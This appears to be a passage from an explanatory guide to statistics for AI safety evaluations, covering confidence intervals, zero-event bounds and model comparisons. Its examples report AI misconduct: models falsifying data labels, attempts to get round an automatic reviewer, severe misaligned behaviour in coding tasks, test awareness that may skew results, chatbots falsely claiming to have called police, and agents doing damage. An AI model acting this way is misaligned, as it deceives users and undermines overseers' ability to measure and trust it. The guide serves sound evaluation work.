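With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% at all sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of them over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too wide.

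Coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% understates the problem for low misbehaviour rates, because the simulations included few rates that low. The researchers drew the rates evenly from the whole scale, so only about 2% of them would have been below 2%. They also ran simulations with fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, where the rarest outcome had a probability of 5%. At a true rate of 1%, coverage is only about 80% even with 300 trials, three times as many as in their largest simulated tests.

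Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works well once the sample is large enough, but they see no reason to rely on it, because the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse in large samples. They also decline to name a sample size at which the normal interval becomes safe. For low rates, the number of events is a better guide to its safety than the number of trials. With 2 events in 10,000 trials, the normal interval still has a negative lower end.

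Later work mostly supports the alternatives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals had the best combined scores for coverage and width on simulated yes-or-no data. In simulations from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), the Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, while the normal interval's was consistently too low.

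The second paper nevertheless prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two events and two non-events to the data before applying the normal formula. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples above 40 because it is simple and similar to Wilson. It is less convincing for very rare behaviour, because for 1 event in 300 trials its lower end is negative too.

Some researchers already use Wilson intervals for behavioural tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes them for agents that operate a computer, and *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the safety rates of robot-control models. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) reports them for a test of how often chatbots claim to have taken protective actions they cannot perform, such as calling the police. Each model had 100 sessions in each scenario. In one scenario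 about a violent argument between partners, Claude Sonnet 5 made such claims in 2 sessions, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%.

These formulas all treat trials as independent, even when the trials resemble one another. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports both Wilson intervals and intervals that allow for dependence, and the latter were typically about four times as wide.

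### How the width depends on the number of trials

The next table gives Wilson intervals for tests of different sizes. The widths are in percentage points.

| Trials | Interval at 1% observed | Width | Interval at 10% observed | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | 4.3% to 21.4% | 17.0 |
| 100 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 5.3 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 11.9 |
| 300 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 2.6 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 6.8 |
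| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 1.3 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.4 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 1.2 |

A test with 50 trials can't produce an observed rate of 1%, because a single event is 2%. The interval around that 2% runs from 0.4% to 10.5%, so a test of this size gives very little evidence about whether a behaviour is rare.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many trials, because the number of events varies by roughly the square root of its expected value. If the true rate is 1%, a test with 300 trials finds 3 events on average, and the count typically varies by about 1.7. With 1,200 trials, the average is 12 events and the typical variation is about 3.4. The variation in the count doubles while the number of trials quadruples, so the variation in the measured rate halves, from 0.57 to 0.29 percentage points.

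The 10% column follows this pattern closely. Going from 100 to 10,000 trials makes the interval about ten times narrower. In the 1% column, the interval shrinks somewhat faster, because the Wilson interval is especially wide when there are only one or two events.

High precision therefore requires many trials. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point in either direction takes about 1,500 trials, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes about 38,000. Running that many trials may be practical for single responses to short prompts, but it is much less practical for agent runs that last hours.

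Lower rates have intervals that are narrower in percentage points but wider relative to the rate itself. With 300 trials, the upper end of the interval is 1.4 times the observed rate when that rate is 10% and 2.9 times when it is 1%. Relative precision depends mainly on the number of events. With ten events, the upper end is about 1.7 times the observed rate in 100 trials and 1.8 times in 1,000.

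Even a very large test can leave a lot of uncertainty about the rate of a rare behaviour. Astra had 34 severe cases in OpenAI's 54,218 simulated Codex tasks, and the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.045% to 0.088%, so the upper end is almost twice the lower end.

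## Reading a result of zero observed cases

When a test produces no events, the observed rate is 0% whether the developer ran ten trials or ten thousand. The true rate may still be above zero, and the number of trials determines how high it could plausibly be. A short formula gives the upper bound, but for most purposes a reader can divide 3 by the number of trials.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

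When k is 0, the binomial formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, the chance that the behaviour never appears in n independent trials if its true rate is p. With 300 trials, the chance of observing no cases is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, about 5% if it is 1%, and 0.2% if it is 2%.

The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

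upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 0.05 is the accepted chance of error. A reader who types 0.95 by mistake gets a bound nearly 60 times too low.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Clean result | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
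| 0 of 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |
| 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Two of these sizes come from public test sets that Kaur examined. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, and a Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Zero observed cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 174 on AdvBench and one in 701 on the SafetyBench subset. The last row corresponds to Apollo Research's finding that Astra never falsified labels in 20,000 runs when the task explained the harm.

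The rule also helps when a card gives only a minimum number of trials. If OpenAI tested Astra as often as Sol, it probably ran at least 286 trials to get the result of "no attempts" to get round the automatic reviewer. The upper bound on Astra's rate of attempts is then about 1% or lower.

The rule became widely known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and a vaccine trial without major side effects. T. A. Louis had covered the same statistical problem in 1981.

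Twelve years later, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one small series.

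Eypasch and colleagues also warn against treating the bound as an estimate. A model with no events in 50 trials has an upper bound of about 6%, and one with no events in 5,000 has a bound of 0.06%. The bounds differ only because the first model's developer ran fewer trials, so they don't show that the first model is a hundred times worse.

### Other confidence levels and a single event

The 3 in the rule applies to 95% confidence, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99% confidence, the bound becomes 4.6/n, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6.

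| Result and statement | Multiplier | With 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No events, 95% upper bound | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| No events, upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 3.7 | 1.2% |
| No events, 99% upper bound | 4.6 | 1.5% |
| One event, 95% upper bound | 4.7 | 1.6% |

Statistical software often still calculates a two-sided 95% interval when there are no events, as does a teaching page from the University of York. The upper limit is then the rate at which the probability of observing no events is 2.5%. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that this interval really gives 97.5% confidence, because the lower limit is 0% and the true rate can't be below that. Two reports of the same result can therefore give upper limits of 1.0% and 1.2% and both be correct, if the first uses a one-sided 95% limit and the second a two-sided interval.

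Other methods give different limits. The Wilson interval for 0 of 300, for example, ends at 1.26%. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that no other popular non-Bayesian method leads to the rule of three.

When one event occurs, the upper bound is the rate at which the probability of seeing one event or none is 5%, which is about 4.7/n. A single failure in 300 trials therefore raises the upper bound from 1.0% to only 1.6%, although it proves that the true rate isn't zero.

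A test with few runs can find zero cases even when the true rate is high. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents in repeated runs of each task, reports two-sided intervals of 0% to 36.9% for tasks with no damage in 8 runs, and 0% to 20.6% for one with none in 16. On another task, an agent did damage in 12 of 32 runs, or 37.5%. If that was the true rate, a single run would show no damage 62.5% of the time, and a set of 8 runs would show none about 2% of the time. The study labels its zeros "no damage observed", which is more accurate than calling the agent safe on those tasks.

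### How many clean trials a claim needs

Developers can rearrange the formula to choose a sample size before a test. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, they need at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) trials with no events.

| Claim | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| True rate below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| True rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
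| True rate below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate takes about ten times as many trials.

A model whose true rate is below 1% can also fail the test. If its true rate is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 trials will be clean. For an 80% chance of a clean result, the true rate would have to be about 0.07%. A developer who expects an occasional event should plan a larger test that allows for some. For example, 473 trials with one event are enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

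*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses this calculation to plan audits of AI research agents. The audits require 99% confidence that a procedure recovers a particular result in less than 5% of episodes. That takes 90 episodes with no recoveries, and the planned audits used 96. Zero recoveries in 96 episodes would support the 5% claim, but a rate of 1% would still be quite plausible, since it would produce the same outcome 38% of the time.

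The same protocol treats a procedure's whole search as one episode, so if a system generates several attempts and selects the best, all of them count as one trial. Counting them separately would multiply n without adding independent tests of the system people will use.

### How the prior decides the Bayesian answer

Like any confidence limit, the rule of three gives a probability for the true rate only if the reader adds a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible rate before the test. After n trials with no observed cases, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each rate p by (1 − p)^n and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

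Observing zero cases in 300 trials multiplies the weight a reader gives to a rate of 1% by 0.05, to a rate of 0.1% by 0.74, and to a rate of 0.01% by 0.97. The result removes most of the weight from rates above 1%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01% or any lower rate. A reader's choice among those low rates still depends mostly on what they believed before the test.

Any beta prior, including the Jeffreys prior, can be treated as a set of imaginary earlier trials. Beta(a, b) stands for a events in a + b trials, and n further trials with no events turn it into Beta(a, b + n). The next table shows five priors and what each implies after 0 events in 300 trials. The last column gives the rate below which 95% of the probability lies.

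| Prior | Imaginary earlier data | Average rate after the test | 95% of probability below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 event in 2 trials | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 in 1 | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.1 in 10 | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 in 100 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 10 in 1,000 | 0.77% | 1.21% |

The last three priors all have an average rate of 1%, but their limits after the same clean test range from 0.19% to 1.21%. Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives the lowest limit because it places more than half of its weight on rates below 0.01%. The clean result removes the little weight it places on high rates and barely changes the rest. Beta(10, 990) could represent a previous model that misbehaved 10 times in 1,000 trials. Its limit is above the rule of three, but this prior makes sense only if the reader thinks the new model closely resembles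 the old one.

The uniform prior nearly reproduces the rule of three. The average rate it gives, 0.33%, is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace used this approach to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral priors don't resolve how to interpret a zero count. The uniform prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for a rare drug reaction. Other neutral priors can bring the upper limit arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler et al. conclude that analysts should build what they actually know into the prior and report the full resulting distribution.

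Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's rate, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior with an average equal to the old rate and a 95% chance that the new rate is no more than five times as high. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper limit is 0.11%.

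That limit is 16 times lower than the one from the rule of three, but the absence of reactions contributed little to it, because even the old agent would have caused no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. Whether 0.11% is reasonable depends on how much the new agent resembles the old one, which the results from the 167 patients can't establish.

The same applies to a developer who believes a new model is safer than its predecessor. The belief may be justified, but a reader who doesn't share it has no reason to accept the resulting limit. For a published safety claim, the rule of three is a better shared starting point because it doesn't depend on the developer's confidence in its own training. A developer with good prior evidence can also report a Bayesian result and state the prior.

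An upper bound can also mislead when someone uses it as an input to another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was about 2% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and about 5% using the average rate from a Bayesian analysis. The cautious-looking bound made the disorder seem less likely because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence.

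### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur avoids specifying a full prior by comparing two possible rates. The model's true rate is either p, which counts as elevated risk, or half of p, which counts as acceptable. Kaur chose half because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size.

Suppose a test has 520 trials and a reader is comparing two candidate rates, 0.1% and 0.05%. If the reader initially thinks the two rates are equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1.

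1. If the rate is 0.1%, a clean result has a probability of 0.999^520, or 59%.
2. If the rate is 0.05%, it has a probability of 0.9995^520, or 77%.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77.
4. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 0.77 to 1, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 44%.

Finding zero cases in 520 prompts therefore changes the probabilities very little at these rates. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, however, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

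The calculation for exactly one event is similar. At the higher rate, an event is about twice as likely in any given trial, but the other 519 trials had no event, which is evidence for the lower rate. The table converts Kaur's results from bits into the factor by which the odds change.

| Rates compared | No events in 520 | One event in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
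| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 towards the lower rate | 1.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 towards the lower rate | 1.99 towards the higher rate |

In 520 trials, a true failure rate of 1% would produce 5.2 failures on average, and a rate of 0.5% would produce 2.6. A single failure is below both averages, so it favours the lower rate. When both possible rates are very low and one is twice the other, a test with no failures is almost certain under either. Finding none then barely changes the odds between them, while finding one nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

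Kaur's "crossing rate" is the rate at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. When comparing a rate of p with a rate of p/2 over n trials, a clean result changes the natural log of the odds in favour of p by about −np/2, and one failure changes it by about ln(2) − np/2. These changes are equal in size when np = ln(2), or p ≈ 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 trials. One failure is more informative than a clean result below that rate and less informative above it.

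Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks, and the arithmetic is correct, but "more informative" is easy to misread. In Kaur's comparison of 1% against 0.5%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, and both results favour the lower rate. This doesn't mean that a clean test could outweigh a failure found somewhere else. One failure favours the lower rate only when the higher of the two rates is above 0.27%, twice the crossing rate.

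### The evidential ceiling

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety, a result with no observed cases reaches the ceiling, since any case would weaken the evidence. To shift the odds by a factor F in favour of a rate of p/2 over a rate of p, a developer needs about 2 × ln(F) / p trials with no observed cases. If p is 1%, that means 138 trials for a factor of 2, 458 for a factor of 10 and 915 for a factor of 100.

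These requirements are stricter than the rule of three because showing that a rate is below 1% takes fewer clean trials than showing that it is nearer 0.5% than 1%. After 299 clean trials, a developer can reject a rate of 1% at the 95% level, but the odds of 0.5% against 1% have risen by a factor of only 4.5.

Kaur bases the required factor on the harm each mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the initial odds are even, then the odds must fall to 1 in 100 before release makes sense. This takes 915 clean trials if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Even 100,000 clean trials can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare behaviours and find other evidence.

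A more effective test can raise the ceiling without more trials. Kaur gives the illustration of an expert attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds shift by a factor of 9. The same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the success rates were 90% and 85%, a failed attack would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The developer therefore has to know the attack's success rate on both kinds of model, and the rate on safe models is particularly hard to measure. The whole attack counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

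### Whether the choice of rates matters

The crossing rate of 0.13% for a 520-prompt test assumes that the safer rate is half the higher one. In general, if the safer rate is a fraction r of the higher rate, the crossing rate is ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]. The next table applies this formula to 520 trials and shows how much each result would shift the odds when the higher rate is 0.1%.

| Lower rate as a share of the higher | Crossing rate | Shift from no events | Shift from one event |
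|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 0.13% | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| 10% | 0.25% | 1.60 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 0.45% | 1.67 | 60 |
| 0% (never occurs) | None | 1.68 | Rules out the lower rate |

The crossing moves only from 0.10% to 0.25% as the lower rate falls from nine tenths to one tenth of the higher, so Kaur's figure is a fair guide to comparisons of that kind. It is not a guide to testing the claim that a model never misbehaves, because one genuine event disproves that claim whatever the rate, and no number of clean trials can prove it.

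The choice of which two rates to compare affects the evidential value of a failure much more than that of a clean result. 520 clean trials can shift the odds against a rate of 0.1% by a factor of at most 1.68, even in favour of a model that never misbehaves. One failure can shift them by a factor of 1.05 or 60, depending on the alternative rate. Kaur's finding that clean tests provide little evidence about rare behaviours therefore depends less on the choice of rates than the exact crossing rate does.

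This comparison also links Kaur's account to the upper bound. Zero observed cases are 20 times as likely from a model that never misbehaves as from one whose true rate equals the 95% upper bound, which is 0.57% for 520 trials. A reader who finds it artificial to compare two candidate rates can use the bound instead.

### Zeros for several behaviours

System cards often report zeros for several behaviours at once. If the grader checked for all of them on the same n trials and found none, one 3/n bound covers the whole list. Suppose a developer grades 300 agent runs for ten kinds of misconduct and finds no cases of any. The rate of runs with at least one of the ten then has an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. No single kind can occur in more runs than that, so the same bound applies to each.

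At least one zero is more likely to occur by chance when there are several separate tests. Suppose each of ten behaviours has its own 300 trials and a true rate of 1%. Each test has about a 5% chance of finding zero cases, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten does. If the true rates are slightly above 1%, a reader who picks out the zeros afterwards and uses the rule of three to claim that each of those rates is at most 1% will make at least one false claim far more than 5% of the time.

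The standard correction divides the 5% chance of error by M, the number of behaviours tested, so the bound for each zero count becomes ln(M/0.05)/n. With ten behaviours and 300 trials each, this is 5.3/300, or about 1.8%. Doubling the number of behaviours to twenty raises the bound only to 2.0%.

M has to include the behaviours that did occur. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bound fails more often than it should if only the zeros are counted. If nine of ten behaviours occurred, counting only the zero would give M = 1 and remove the correction. The same correction applies on shared trials when some behaviours occurred and the reader picks out those that didn't.

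For very long lists, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) gives an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of categories. It applies when each trial falls into exactly one category. One example in the paper is a New Zealand report on 58 new cancer cases among young Maori women, in which 38 of 75 listed cancer types didn't appear. With 300 trials, the formula gives an upper bound of about 2.2% for every unseen category. The simpler correction gives a smaller upper bound for lists of up to about 40 categories, so it is usually the better choice for a system card.

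If all ten separate tests are clean, the sum of their true rates has an upper bound of about 3/300, or 1%, because the chance that all ten are clean depends on that sum. This holds only if the developer fixed the list of tests beforehand and included every test on it. Adding up ten separate bounds of 1% would give 10%, which is far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because this pessimism builds up when someone combines several bounds.

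### When the rule doesn't apply

The rule of three applies only when the observed count is exactly zero, not when the developer has rounded a small rate to 0%. It also assumes that trials are independent and that the grader catches every event. If either assumption fails, the bound is usually too low.

The most serious problem is training on the test prompts. Suppose a model fails on some of 300 prompts, and the developer trains it on those prompts until the failures disappear. A second run may then show no failures even if the model still fails on 5% of similar prompts it hasn't seen. The 300 prompts no longer represent the wider pool, because the developer changed the model to pass them. A count of zero can support an upper bound on the failure rate only if the prompts are new and had no influence on training.

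A developer can cause a milder form of the same problem without training on any prompt. Suppose it saves 20 versions of a model during training, each with a true rate of 1%, tests each on 300 fresh trials and releases one with no observed cases. The chance that at least one version will show no cases by luck is 63%. The upper bound for the released version would be just below its true rate of 1%. Testing that version again on new trials would fix this, as long as the developer reports the second result whatever it is.

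Stopping when the result looks clean can also invalidate the rule, depending on what happened in earlier trials. If the developer counts from the first trial and no event has occurred, it can stop at any point and use 3/n for the trials completed. The bound would be false only if more than about 3/p trials passed without an event, where p is the true event rate. This has at most a 5% chance of happening, whenever the developer stops.

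A zero count is misleading if the developer discarded an event and restarted the count. Even at a true rate of 1%, a run of 300 trials without an event will occur after about 1,900 trials on average. Reporting only that run would hide about 19 events. Restarting the count is legitimate if the developer changed the model after a failure, but the developer should disclose the restart and include the earlier version's results.

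Extending a test after a failure causes a smaller error. Suppose a developer wants to show that the rate is below 1% and plans 299 clean trials. It extends the test to 473 trials if there is one failure, and to 628 if there is a second. Each total would support the claim if the developer had fixed it in advance. But the extensions give a model with a true rate of exactly 1% three chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 9%. The developer can avoid this by fixing the number of trials before the test or by using a method designed for repeated checks.

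## Judging whether one model misbehaves less often than another

System cards often compare a new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, with better scores than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of evaluations. OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

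Two models with the same true misbehaviour rate will usually get somewhat different results, so readers judging a claimed improvement need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Why comparing two intervals by eye misleads

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when there is strong evidence that their misbehaviour rates differ, so the common shortcut of inferring from overlap that there is no real difference can be wrong.

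*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested how four language models respond when given a description of the user's current state, such as their focus and capacity. Human raters checked 360 cases for safety failures, such as advising someone with symptoms of a stroke to wait. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 8 of 90 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra in none of 90. The exact 95% intervals, 3.9% to 16.8% and 0% to 4.0%, overlap slightly. But if the two models had the same true rate, a split as uneven as 8 to 0 would occur in about 0.7% of tests.

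Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test, because the two estimated rates are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. If each rate has a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.4s, rather than 2s. A gap of 2.8s is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. Two normal 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9s.

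Checking whether the new model's observed rate falls outside the old model's interval is too lenient, because it ignores the uncertainty in the new rate. If the two rates have equal standard errors, this check would indicate a difference about 17% of the time when there was none.

### An interval and a test for the difference

A better approach is to calculate one interval for the difference itself. The Newcombe method, named after the statistician Robert Newcombe, builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If the observed rates are r₁ and r₂, and their Wilson intervals run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the interval for r₁ − r₂ is

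lower end = (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²)

upper end = (r₁ − r₂) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²)

In another PresenceBench comparison, four models failed in 6 of 72 cases when the prompt included the user's state and instructions on how to adapt to it, and in 1 of 72 when it included neither. These counts compare two prompts, but the calculation would be the same for two models.

1. The observed rates are 8.33% and 1.39%, a difference of 6.94 percentage points.
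2. The Wilson intervals are 3.88% to 17.01% and 0.25% to 7.46%.
3. The lower end is 6.94 − √(4.46² + 6.07²), or −0.6 points.
4. The upper end is 6.94 + √(8.68² + 1.14²), or 15.7 points.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true rates were equal. The test holds the total of 7 failures fixed and calculates how likely each split between two groups of 72 cases would be. At least 6 of the 7 would fall in the group with instructions 5.8% of the time, and at least 6 would fall in the other group equally often, so the two-sided p-value is 0.116.

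The counts don't prove that the added instructions increase failures, because the interval includes zero and the p-value is above 0.05. They don't show that the two prompts are equally safe either, because the interval also includes an increase of 15 points, which would be a serious problem. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues treat the gap as a hypothesis to test in a larger study, which seems right.

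A test with only 72 cases per group would probably miss a real difference. If the true rates were exactly 8.3% and 1.4%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only about 31% of the time. The result also depends on very few cases. If raters had counted the one failure in the group without instructions as a pass, the split would have been 6 to 0 and the p-value 0.028.

### When both models face the same scenarios

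Fisher's test and the Newcombe interval assume two independent sets of trials. Developers often run both models on the same scenarios, and a paired test can take that matching into account.

Suppose an old model fails on 12 of 300 scenarios and a new one fails on 5 of the same 300. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.14. But if the old model also failed on all 5 scenarios that the new one failed, the models differ on only 7 scenarios, and the new one did better on all of them. If there were no real difference between the models, each of those 7 would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all 7 would favour the same model is 2 × 0.5⁷, or 1.6%.

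This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. It leaves out scenarios that both models fail or both pass, because they don't favour either model. The test can't be computed from the two overall rates alone, so the developer has to publish how many scenarios only the old model failed and how many only the new one failed.

Pairing helps most when the two models tend to fail on the same scenarios. If the two models in the example had no failures in common, the paired test would compare 12 with 5 and give about the same p-value as Fisher's test.

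### Checking the claim that Astra halved severe misconduct

OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is one of the few that a reader can check. OpenAI writes in its safety overview that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts are 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, out of 54,218 Codex tasks for each model.

The difference is 0.072 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval of 0.035 to 0.111, or about 3.5 to 11 fewer severe cases per 10,000 tasks. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002, so chance is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

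The claim of "half" should come with a confidence interval for the ratio of Astra's flags to Sol's. Because both models had the same number of tasks, a reader can calculate this from Astra's share of the 107 flags, which is 31.8% with a Wilson interval of 23.7% to 41.1%. Dividing each end of that interval by Sol's corresponding share gives a ratio between 0.31 and 0.70. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, but the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 30% or as large as 69%.

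Both models faced the same tasks, so a paired test would be better. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks led to a severe flag for both models, but the result holds whatever that number is. If there were no such tasks, McNemar's test would compare 34 with 73 and again give a p-value of about 0.0002. Any overlap would lower the p-value. If there were ten such tasks, for example, the test would compare 24 with 63.

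These calculations assume that the tasks are independent and that the monitor spots misconduct equally well in both models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's, which could also explain the difference. When OpenAI excluded every task in which it had found signs of such awareness in either model, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. OpenAI gives no counts for the remaining tasks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for that figure.

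Apollo Research found a much larger gap between the same two models, but its samples were very uneven. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. The difference is 35.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 27 to 46. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Sol's 100 runs, so another 10,000 runs of Astra would barely narrow the interval.

### How many trials a comparison needs

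The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect only an improvement, needs about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A two-sided test, which could also detect a deterioration, needs about 4,670.

A standard formula reproduces both figures:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

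Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates, a is 1.64 for the one-sided test and 1.96 for the two-sided one, and b is 0.84 for 80% power. For rare behaviours, the number of trials needed to detect a halving is roughly inversely proportional to the rate. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4% takes about 430 trials per model in a one-sided test, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000. OpenAI could measure Astra's improvement on such a rare behaviour only because it had more than 54,000 tasks.

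Kaur also simulated the power of public test sets to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%:

| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The table uses assumed rates, so it shows what tests of these sizes could detect, not how well the test sets measure harm. XSTest's 250 prompts, for instance, are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too often.

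A clean result on AdvBench can support a claim that a model's rate is below 1%, but the same test would miss a drop from 1% to 0.5% between two models more than three times out of four. Comparing two models is harder than checking one against a fixed limit, partly because both rates are uncertain. A developer needs about 2,000 trials to have 80% power to show that a model with a true rate of 0.5% is below a fixed limit of 1%. If the 1% is instead the unknown rate of an older model, the developer needs nearly twice as many trials on each model.

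Small tests also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With 520 prompts per model and rates around 1%, a difference is significant on a two-sided Fisher's test only with a split such as 6 misbehaviours to 0 or 8 to 1. A developer whose new model halved the true rate would therefore either find no significant difference or report a reduction of nearly 90% or more.

Showing that two models misbehave at similar rates also takes a large sample. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a "comparably low rate" of misaligned behaviour overall to Opus 4.5. Finding no significant difference can't establish this, because a small enough test would nearly always find none. The developer should decide in advance how large an increase would matter, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below that threshold. If both models have a true rate of 1%, a test needs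 about 4,900 trials per model to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of half a percentage point, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

### Comparing many behaviours at once

A system card may compare two models on dozens of behaviours. If a developer tests 40 independent behaviours at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average, two of the 40 would appear to have changed.

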